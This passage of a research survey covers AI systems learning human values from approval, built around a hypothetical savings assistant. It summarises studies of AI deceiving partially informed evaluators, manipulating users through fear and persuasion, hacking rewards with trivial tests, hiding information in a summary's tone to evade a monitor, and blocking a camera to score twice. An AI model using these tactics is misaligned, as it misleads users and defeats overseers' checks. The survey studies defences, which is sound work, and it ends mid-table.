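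Experiments on people are one source, provided there is a rule for interpreting the results. The designers of the savings assistant could ask the frightened users again a week later. If approval fell from 87% to about 26%, most people would conclude that fear had distorted the first answer. This assumes that a lasting preference is a better guide than one that fades within days. That seems reasonable for savings plans, but it can fail. Someone who comes home from a funeral resolving to phone their mother more often may stop within a week, and the resolution could still be the better guide to what they care about.

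Designers could also collect judgements about what counts as a bias. Most people would agree that an irrelevant number shouldn't change the price someone pays for wine, and people often write comments like "she only said that because she was upset". A language model can learn to predict such comments, but somebody still has to decide that they are the right standard. Armstrong and Mindermann describe several studies in which people disagreed. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who relied on such judgements would have to decide whose to use and when to ask for them.

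A third source is second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who smokes every day may wish they didn't want to. If a savings user has said in advance that they don't trust decisions they make when scared, the assistant could give less weight to their approval when they are scared. It wouldn't have to decide what counts as a bias for everyone else.

Such statements are also behaviour, however, so the theorem covers them. The assistant has to assume that people mean what they say about themselves and are right about it. According to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

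A designer might also look at how a decision came about. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. Instead of folding and letting him win, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same action.

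If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would tell us her motive, provided we knew what each part of the program represented. Nobody yet has such a mapping for the human brain. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would need normative assumptions to interpret that too.

A fairly narrow assumption can sometimes be enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who choose between two options without knowing all the facts, and assumes that their preferences consist of how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. It finds that harder cases make these preferences easier to identify. When the facts are clear, everyone chooses the same way however they weigh the two mistakes, but in uncertain cases people's choices show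 which mistake they more want to avoid. Under suitable conditions, the method can identify people's exact preferences even when they don't decide optimally. But the learner does not influence the decisions it observes.

### Modelling temptation, ignorance and learning

Researchers who build working systems usually choose one or two departures from perfect rationality and write them into the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards immediate rewards. In one version of this bias, a reward $d$ days away is worth only $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Someone with this bias prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like only 55. They also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, since these feel like about 3.4 and 3.2. When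 the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the 100.

Evans and colleagues distinguish people who don't foresee such reversals from people who do. In their simulated town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A learner that treats every departure from the best route as random error would explain both journeys poorly.

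The algorithm uses Bayes' theorem to work out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explain the journeys. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's longer route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred that they preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

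Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same three journeys, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this may not be a real majority. Their answers also can't prove the algorithm right, because the person in the example has no true preference to compare them with. But they do show that many people don't assume someone's most frequent choice is their favorite.

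False beliefs produced further ambiguity. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The algorithm and the human judges kept both explanations open. A savings assistant could likewise allow for the possibility that a user approved of the plan only because they didn't know about the withdrawal penalty.

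None of these models include an AI that influences the person. The doughnut shop tempts Alice, but its location doesn't change in response to what she does. A savings assistant can choose when and how to tempt its user, so its model of the user would have to predict the effect of each choice.

People may also be learning what they like, or how to get what they want, while the AI watches them. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) drops the usual assumption that a person has fixed habits and instead simulates people who improve by trial and error. Its first example is a person who prefers either apples or bananas and has two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. If the buttons instead give fruit at random, a person who understands this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing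 about their taste. A learner who gets a fruit they like will tend to press the same button again, which reveals their taste.

Giles and Chan then simulated a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible sets of preferences, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the people were learning but the algorithm assumed fixed habits, the probability it gave to the true preferences barely rose above 4%, even after about 180 journeys. Errors about the details of the learning process mattered less. With one kind of learner, the algorithm still gave the true preferences a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings, provided it assumed that the person was learning.

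Learners weren't always more informative. In the grid, people with fixed habits revealed more than learners did if they made few random errors. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and they learned from the consequences of their own actions, with no AI trying to influence them.

Suppose a user of the savings assistant turns the plan down on Monday, hears the frightening pitch on Tuesday and accepts on Wednesday. A model that assumes people change their minds only by learning would treat the change as an improvement and give more weight to Wednesday's answer. To avoid this, the model would need to distinguish between learning and manipulation by the assistant.

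### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An AI can also win approval by controlling what people see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened, guess the rest, and rate what they believe happened. Standard RLHF treats their ratings as if they had seen everything, so with unlimited data it finds the behaviour that looks best to them.

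They prove that when the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the AI must do at least one of two things. In deceptive inflation, it makes people overrate its work more than they otherwise would. In overjustification, it gives up too much to stop people underrating its work. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

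Lang and colleagues then gave the learner a correct model of what the evaluator believes after seeing each piece of evidence. They tested this in four small simulations of an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for a simulated user to read. The assistant could hide error messages in two of the simulations and fill the log with unnecessary detail in the other two. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four, while the version with the belief model learned the best behaviour in three.

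In the remaining simulation, the assistant kept hiding errors even though the learner had a perfect model of the user's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the user's rating reveals only an average of the two cases. Suppose the user considers them equally likely and gives a rating of 6. An honest installation could be worth 10 and one with error messages switched off worth 2, or the other way round, and no amount of feedback could show which. The feedback left a similar ambiguity in one of the three successful simulations, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

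This research includes some of the AI's influence, because the assistant's actions determine what appears in the log and therefore what the user believes. But it leaves out changes in the evaluator's inner state, such as mood, and what the AI tells people directly. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that their value is rising, but they set this case aside. A savings assistant works mostly by talking, so most of its influence would fall outside their model.

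They also concede that nobody forms detailed beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The true value of an outcome and the rating it receives are then

$$\text{value} = \sum_f \lambda_f R_f \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \sum_f \epsilon_f R_f$$

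where $R_f$ is how much the evaluator likes feature $f$, $\lambda_f$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $\epsilon_f$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. If the learner knows the beliefs, it can use the ratings to work out $R$ and then apply $R$ to what really happened.

A made-up savings example shows how this corrects for a hidden penalty. A user hears about a plan with low fees and rates it 2, unaware that it also has a withdrawal penalty. The assistant then describes a second plan with equally low fees and a similar penalty, but mentions the penalty this time, and the user rates the plan −1. Low fees must be worth 2 to this user and the penalty −3, so the first plan was also worth −1, even though the user rated it 2.

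Without the second rating, the penalty could have had any value, even a positive one. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The feedback is then consistent with the evaluator liking security flaws. Adding a fifth block with a flaw that the evaluator does notice solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the earlier one. In general, the learner can recover the true values if every mix of features that might really occur can be reproduced by combining the mixes people believe they see in the things they rate. Users of the savings assistant therefore have to learn about the penalty at least some of the time.

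The designers don't need to know exactly which concepts a person uses. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every pair of true values and ratings that the person's real model could produce, and if the ratings still determine the true values under the broader model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most human concepts in some form. They haven't tried this, and the results so far are purely mathematical.

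Their method is also subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The designer can't tell from ratings alone whether a given model describes what people really believe. A model with a single feature called "goodness" can always reproduce both the ratings and the true values, but the designer can't write it down without knowing how good everything really is. Lang and Forré say that a useful model should be easier to specify than the values it helps to find.

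Lang and Forré mostly leave open how the set of things that people rate came about, so they don't model an AI that chooses what to show. They also assume that $R$ stays the same from one rating to the next. If a frightening pitch changes only the user's beliefs, only $\epsilon$ changes, and the learner can correct for it. But a pitch that also changes what the user cares about changes $R$, so the ratings before and after it measure different things.

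## What if the model of human psychology is wrong, or is used to exploit people?

An assistant that accounts for fear when it interprets a user's approval needs an accurate estimate of how often frightened users approve plans they don't want. If the estimate is too low, the assistant will trust their approval too much, and if it is too high, too little. But an assistant with an accurate estimate could also use it to get people to say yes by frightening them.

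### How much harm can a small mistake do?

No human model will be exactly right. As Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. A designer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from people's actions instead of their ratings but also uses a human model to infer their values.

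*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging result and one hopeful one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as deciding how hard to fire an engine. For any such task and any set of observations, the paper shows how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the learner's data. This hardly affects how well the model fits overall, but those actions are the learner's only evidence about the person's values.

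The hopeful answer is a bound on the average error:

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the numbers that describe the person's true values, and $\tilde\theta$ for the learner's estimate of them. The right-hand side measures how far the model's predictions, $\tilde\pi$, differ from the person's real behaviour, $\pi^*$, so halving that difference halves the bound.

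The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and $c$ measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if an option starts to lose its appeal as a person cares more about something, it can't become appealing again as they care even more. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because they come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but that a simple navigation task can violate it. Savers might violate it too. People who care little about security may keep their money within reach to spend it, people who care more may lock it away, and people who care about nothing else may keep it within reach for emergencies.

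Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with various biases, and then on ten real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and the learner had to infer where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers shifted its human model from near-perfect play towards how the ten people really played. This is encouraging, but every change made the model more accurate, and designers revising a theory of human psychology don't know which changes will do that.

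Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. They also consider Hong and colleagues' measure of error misleading, because two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure compares the rankings on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. Reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated. They prove that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce an error that large.

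Suppose, for example, that a user values money next year at 96% of money today, but the learner assumes 95%. The user gives up £950 now for £1,000 next year, which they value at £960, so they gain £10. Under the learner's assumption the exchange gains them nothing, so it has to infer some other reason for the choice, worth £10. If the sums were £950,000 and £1 million, the same error of one percentage point would produce an imaginary reason worth £10,000.

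Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how the world responds to a person's actions. A wrong value of $\beta$, the noise parameter in the Boltzmann rule, does not cause this damage, because it scales all the values up or down without changing their order.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, so one badly misjudged reward function counts as a failure even if the learner would get most others right. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem. Hong and colleagues show that ordinary biases can be fairly harmless.

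However, the learner in these studies watches people without influencing them. Hong and colleagues consider their worst case unlikely because someone would have to place the human model's errors exactly where the learner's data are. A savings assistant that chooses its pitches by the approval they get also chooses its own data. It will tend to collect ratings where its human model overrates approval, so the worst case is more relevant to it than to a learner that only watches.

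Going back to the plain Boltzmann rule wouldn't be safer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with learners that always used the Boltzmann rule. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than differences between the irrationalities did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward without noticing a much better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the person considers the nearby reward almost as good as the distant one.

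### Too little trust and too much

Suppose the assistant's model of human psychology mistakes a plain explanation for a frightening one, perhaps because it mentions old age. The user calmly approves. With the figures from the earlier example, this should raise the estimated chance that they want the plan from 20% to 69%, but the assistant raises it only to 22%. Even if the assistant counted every further yes as new evidence, the user would have to say yes 20 times to raise the estimate as much as one calm yes should.

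A wrong model of human psychology makes the assistant paternalistic, which then overrides what users say on the grounds that they can't mean it. Users would struggle to correct the mistake, since insisting only produces more of the approval that the assistant discounts. The assistant can also override people who really are frightened. Someone who watched a parent grow old in poverty may have good reason for their fear and want the plan because of it.

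The opposite mistake is to miss a tactic. Suppose the human model allows for fear but not for flattery, and flattery works just as well. The assistant will then overrate approval from flattered users, just as the naive model overrated approval from frightened ones. If flattery is easy to carry out, an assistant that learns by trial and error will discover that it gets approval.

Optimisation rewards the assistant for finding approval that its model of human psychology overvalues, but gives it no reason to seek out approval that the model undervalues. A model that covers 99 manipulation tactics correctly and misses one may therefore give little protection if the assistant can find the missing one. Designers could make the assistant distrust approval that follows any unfamiliar pitch, but it would then also ignore more people who mean what they say.

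### The same knowledge predicts what will work

To discount a thumbs-up using Bayes' theorem, the assistant needs the overall chance of getting one after each pitch, which was 87% for the frightening pitch and 26% for the plain one. Making the correction therefore requires working out how well each pitch wins approval. The 87% is a reason to distrust the approval if the assistant scores pitches by what users want, but a reason to frighten people if it scores them by approval.

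Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that knowledge of human biases is particularly dangerous. They distinguish between a person's preferences, irrationalities and behaviour, which results from the other two. A system that can predict behaviour has power over people, whatever its aim. A system with information about only their preferences has to offer them something they value to achieve its aim, whereas one with information about only their irrationalities can achieve it just by exploiting those irrationalities.

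An AI that is meant to end up with good aims can also be dangerous during development. Observation alone can't separate preferences from biases, so Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to try out assumptions, see what the AI does and make corrections. Until they finish, the AI's aims are partly wrong, and everything it learns about people makes it better at pursuing those aims. It might use that knowledge to prevent further corrections.

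They illustrate the argument with a simulated recommender system that shows a user one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Five numbers describe how a video matches things people enjoy, such as its genre and story. Five more describe tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and weaknesses. The chance that they watch to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

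where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and their weaknesses. The system earns a point whenever the user finishes a video. The user gains $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else, so the tricks do nothing for them.

Suppose one video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.7$. It is worth 5 points to the user, who has a 47% chance of finishing it. A second video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. It leaves the user 5 points worse off, but they have a 78% chance of finishing it, so the system recommends the second video.

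Gorman and Armstrong compared systems that started with different knowledge and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. All but one of the systems tried to get users to watch videos to the end.

| What the system knows at first | What it aims for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes and weaknesses | Finished videos | Users finish about 77% of videos and lose about 2.4 points |
| Tastes only | Finished videos | Users lose least at first, then more as it learns their weaknesses |
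| Weaknesses only | Finished videos | Users lose most at first, then less as it learns their tastes |
| Nothing | Finished videos | Users finish under 40% at first, then more as it learns |
| Tastes and weaknesses | The video the user would most enjoy | Users finish about 46% and gain about 3 points |

The paper concludes that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and recommends that AI learn values directly instead of learning biases and working back from behaviour. The simulation supports that conclusion only for the early stages. All the systems that aim for finished videos approach the same result as they learn, a loss of about 2.4 points. The system in the bottom row also starts with full knowledge of users, but it makes them better off. So a system's aim determines whether it harms users in the long run, and its starting knowledge affects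 how soon that harm reaches its final level.

The simulation also labels five features as tastes and five as weaknesses, which assumes away the difficult problem of telling them apart. A real viewer may enjoy a cliffhanger, and watching what people finish won't show whether the cliffhanger satisfies a taste or exploits a weakness.

### Can models predict how far someone will be swayed?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models can tell from a conversation how much it changed someone's mind. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either helpful or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Some versions also used the participant's personal profile. Participants rated a related belief from 0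 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. The odds that a participant's belief moved in the harmful direction were twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

Four language models then read each conversation and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is well above chance, but the best predictions, from GPT-4o, were wrong by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change their mind. Without participants' profiles, two of the four models did slightly worse than this no-change prediction. Adding profiles made little difference for most of the models.

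Tools for spotting manipulation were even less useful for this purpose. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from earlier work, most of which rate a conversation for signs of deception or manipulative tactics. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14. Even a tool that detects a frightening pitch perfectly might not show how much to discount the approval that follows.

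All four predictors date from 2024 or 2025 and had no special training for the task, so newer or specialised models may do better. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. Almost all of its data came from one chatbot, although a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash found changes of about the same size.

### Changing minds without knowing much about them

AI is much better at changing people's minds than these predictions might suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

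On a 100-point scale, AI moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, 5.6 further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 further than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

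The fourth experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

The advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI can write. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner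 was making things up.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes talking to a stranger, which many people wouldn't do in ordinary life. The experiments tested what AI can do when told to persuade, which is different from learning to manipulate users for their approval.

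Still, persuading people on average may be easier than predicting how far one person will move. A savings assistant can raise approval with a pitch that works on most users. But to correct its estimate for a particular user, rather than apply an average correction, it has to know how far the pitch moved that user. The evidence so far suggests that AI is better at persuading people on average, which is enough to exploit them, than at the prediction needed for individual corrections.

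### Keeping the knowledge away from the assistant

Gorman and Armstrong's advice to teach AI about values but not biases would be hard to follow with a language model. GPT-4o predicted belief change from conversations better than chance, without being trained to do so. A savings assistant could also learn from its ratings that frightened users approve more often, even if it was never given a list of biases, much as the recommender system learned its users' weaknesses. And if persuasion depends largely on the number of claims, an assistant can be very persuasive with little knowledge of psychology.

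Another option is to give the model of human psychology to a separate evaluator. The assistant would talk to users, and the evaluator would read the conversations, discount suspect approval and give the assistant only the corrected score. This keeps the assistant from directly using the model to exploit people's weaknesses, and it lets designers inspect and repair the model separately. If the evaluator correctly discounted approval won through fear, the assistant would have no reason to learn to frighten people.

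But even if the assistant never saw the human model, it could still learn which pitches the evaluator overrates, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues got around its judge. An evaluator as inaccurate as the predictors Shen and colleagues tested would make many errors for the assistant to exploit. Anyone with access to the evaluator could also use it to find the pitch that sells best, because it has to predict how well each pitch works to make its corrections. A separate evaluator therefore helps only if the developer protects it and keeps checking its judgements against people's real reactions.

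Designers could also limit the length and speed of the assistant's messages instead of restricting what it knows. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues provides direct evidence that shorter, slower messages reduce persuasion, and such a limit doesn't depend on a correct theory of human psychology. But it makes the assistant less useful to people who want an explanation, since participants who talked to the restricted AI felt that they had learned less. The restricted assistant is also still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so it could easily persuade someone to choose the wrong savings plan.

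## Which changes to feedback and training reduce the problem?

A developer can change the feedback an assistant learns from by changing when its behaviour is judged, who or what judges it, or what training rewards. Making messages shorter and slower, by contrast, weakens all persuasion, including honest explanation. Most of the ideas for changing feedback date from 2022 to 2025, and much of the work from 2026 examines what happens when a trained model does the judging.

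### Rating advice after its consequences

A user who taps thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is rating a forecast that the assistant has just helped to form. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, postpone the rating until the forecast no longer matters. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who can be a person or a language model.
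2. The user decides what to do.
3. A world model, here another language model, simulates what follows from the decision.
4. The user, or someone rating on their behalf, sees this outcome and then rates the chatbot.
5. Training makes the higher-rated behaviour more common.

The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so if the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still lacks it, and the buyer finds out before rating.

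Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers in an online shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 scored 0.8. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

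| Feedback in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Two hundred people then shopped with a newer model, Llama-3-8B, trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Right after deciding, they rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the rating for the immediate-feedback version fell to 2.65, while the rating for the hindsight version barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight. A developer who looked only at the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer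 the more honest chatbot.

The study gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that the chatbot couldn't change. The theory behind the method likewise treats the user's preferences as fixed. People who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they couldn't learn in hindsight that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

The simulated period also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach those of a fully informed judge as this period grows. If each year counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the years after the first $n$ carry a share $\gamma^n$ of the total weight over an unlimited future. With $\gamma$ at 0.96, a user who sees one simulated year of a savings plan misses 96% of that weight, and a user who sees ten years still misses 66%. Simulating another decade takes little effort,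 but a list of features isn't enough to predict how someone's life will go in year fifteen. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, long-running situations will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

### Approving each step in advance

A savings assistant can also spread its manipulation over several messages. It might ask a seemingly friendly question about the last winter of the user's grandmother, then use the answer two messages later to frighten the user. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the final thumbs-up back to the question.

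Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), does not credit a step for its later consequences. After each step, an overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without looking at what happens next. Training then adjusts the step using only its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that make sense to the overseer. MONA resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent but adds a training procedure and experiments.

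Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the overseer rates the question about the grandmother at 0.2 and a question about the user's roof at 0.3. The first leads to a thumbs-up 87% of the time and the second 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected later reward to the rating, counting a thumbs-up as 1, so the question about the grandmother scores higher, 1.07 to 0.56. The new method uses only the overseer's ratings, which favors the question about the roof.

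Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. With the new method, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests.

The second setting comes closer to persuasion. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.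 Under the new method, it scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality hardly affected its decisions.

The third setting is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original project's data to confirm that agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after the new method. The original overseer had the exact value of every step, which no real overseer has, so Heath replaced it with trained classifiers.

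| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Stepwise, with an exact overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Stepwise, with the best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is weak evidence of safety because that agent probably hadn't learned enough to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it mostly failed to do anything useful, such as pushing one box into a hole.

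Stepwise approval doesn't prevent manipulation that fits into a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If the assistant delivers the whole frightening pitch in one message and immediately gets a thumbs-up, it has the same incentive as before. The agent still gains by making the overseer think a step will turn out well. It also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend the method for the systems of January 2025. They were preparing for systems whose plans people can't follow.

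### When does later judgement help?

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this method directly and argue that relying on evaluators' foresight, without showing them the outcome, is safer for future superhuman models.

Their evidence is a variation on the loan experiment. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, instead of asking an overseer to judge it, and let the copy decide on the loan. They rewarded the summary based only on whether that decision was correct. The hidden messages came back, and the summary's tone swayed the copy much as an assistant's pitch sways a user.

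Outcome feedback failed in that experiment even though nobody's standards changed, because it rewarded a forbidden method that led to a high-scoring result. The same thing happens if the savings assistant frightens a user into a plan that suits them. The user is content ten years later, so a rating based on the result will reward the assistant for frightening them.

A further problem arises when the influence changes the judge. Suppose a user gives a weight of 1 to security and a weight of 3 to having money within reach. The ten-year plan adds 2 points of security and takes away 2 points of access, so its value to this user is

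$$1 \times 2 + 3 \times (-2) = -4$$

In one version of the story, the assistant hides the withdrawal penalty. The user believes they will lose no access and rates the plan at 2. Then the roof leaks, they pay the penalty, and their rating falls to −4. Hindsight corrects the rating here, because the user has learned about the penalty and their standards haven't changed.

In the other version, the assistant mentions the penalty but frightens the user so much that their two weights swap permanently. The user now rates the plan at $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-2) = 4$. When the roof leaks, they pay the penalty and still rate the plan at 4, because they now care most about security.

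| What the assistant did | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the consequences | Value by the user's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid the withdrawal penalty | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Permanently changed what the user cares about | 4 | 4 | −4 |

More information makes no difference in the second case, because the user was never mistaken about the facts. So the two positions are compatible. Later judgement helps when the person has learned more and still judges by standards the AI hasn't changed. It fails when the AI has changed those standards, or when people object to the method but rate only the result.

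Passing fear falls between the two versions. A user who rates the plan a week later may have calmed down and returned to their old standards without learning anything new. Simulated hindsight doesn't give them time to calm down if they watch the simulation straight after the pitch. But waiting introduces its own bias. Kanwal and Tran report that experiments have found people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested. A saver who was unsure at the start may therefore approve of the plan later partly because they bought it.

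A developer could judge a conversation using facts learned later and standards set earlier. The user would write down before the conversation what a good result would be, and someone would later check the outcome against that. The shop study did roughly this by assigning each person a requirement. But the check would also protect bad standards, including those of a user who wanted money to be easy to access for gambling.

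### Penalising changes in preferences

If the danger is that an AI will change what people want, training can penalise such changes directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed this for systems that choose what people see in a feed:

1. Collect records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer users' preferences from those choices and predict how they will change.
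3. Use the model to simulate users' preferences under a new recommender.
4. Predict the same users' preferences under a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.
5. Train the new recommender to show items that would also appeal to users with their initial preferences and to users who had seen random items.

The objective at each moment is

$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

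where $\hat r$ is how engaging the chosen item is, $u_t$ are the user's preferences now, $u_0$ are their initial preferences, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ are the preferences they would have had with random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the last two terms count. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally.

They tested the method on simulated users who behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows total engagement by each set of preferences.

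| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
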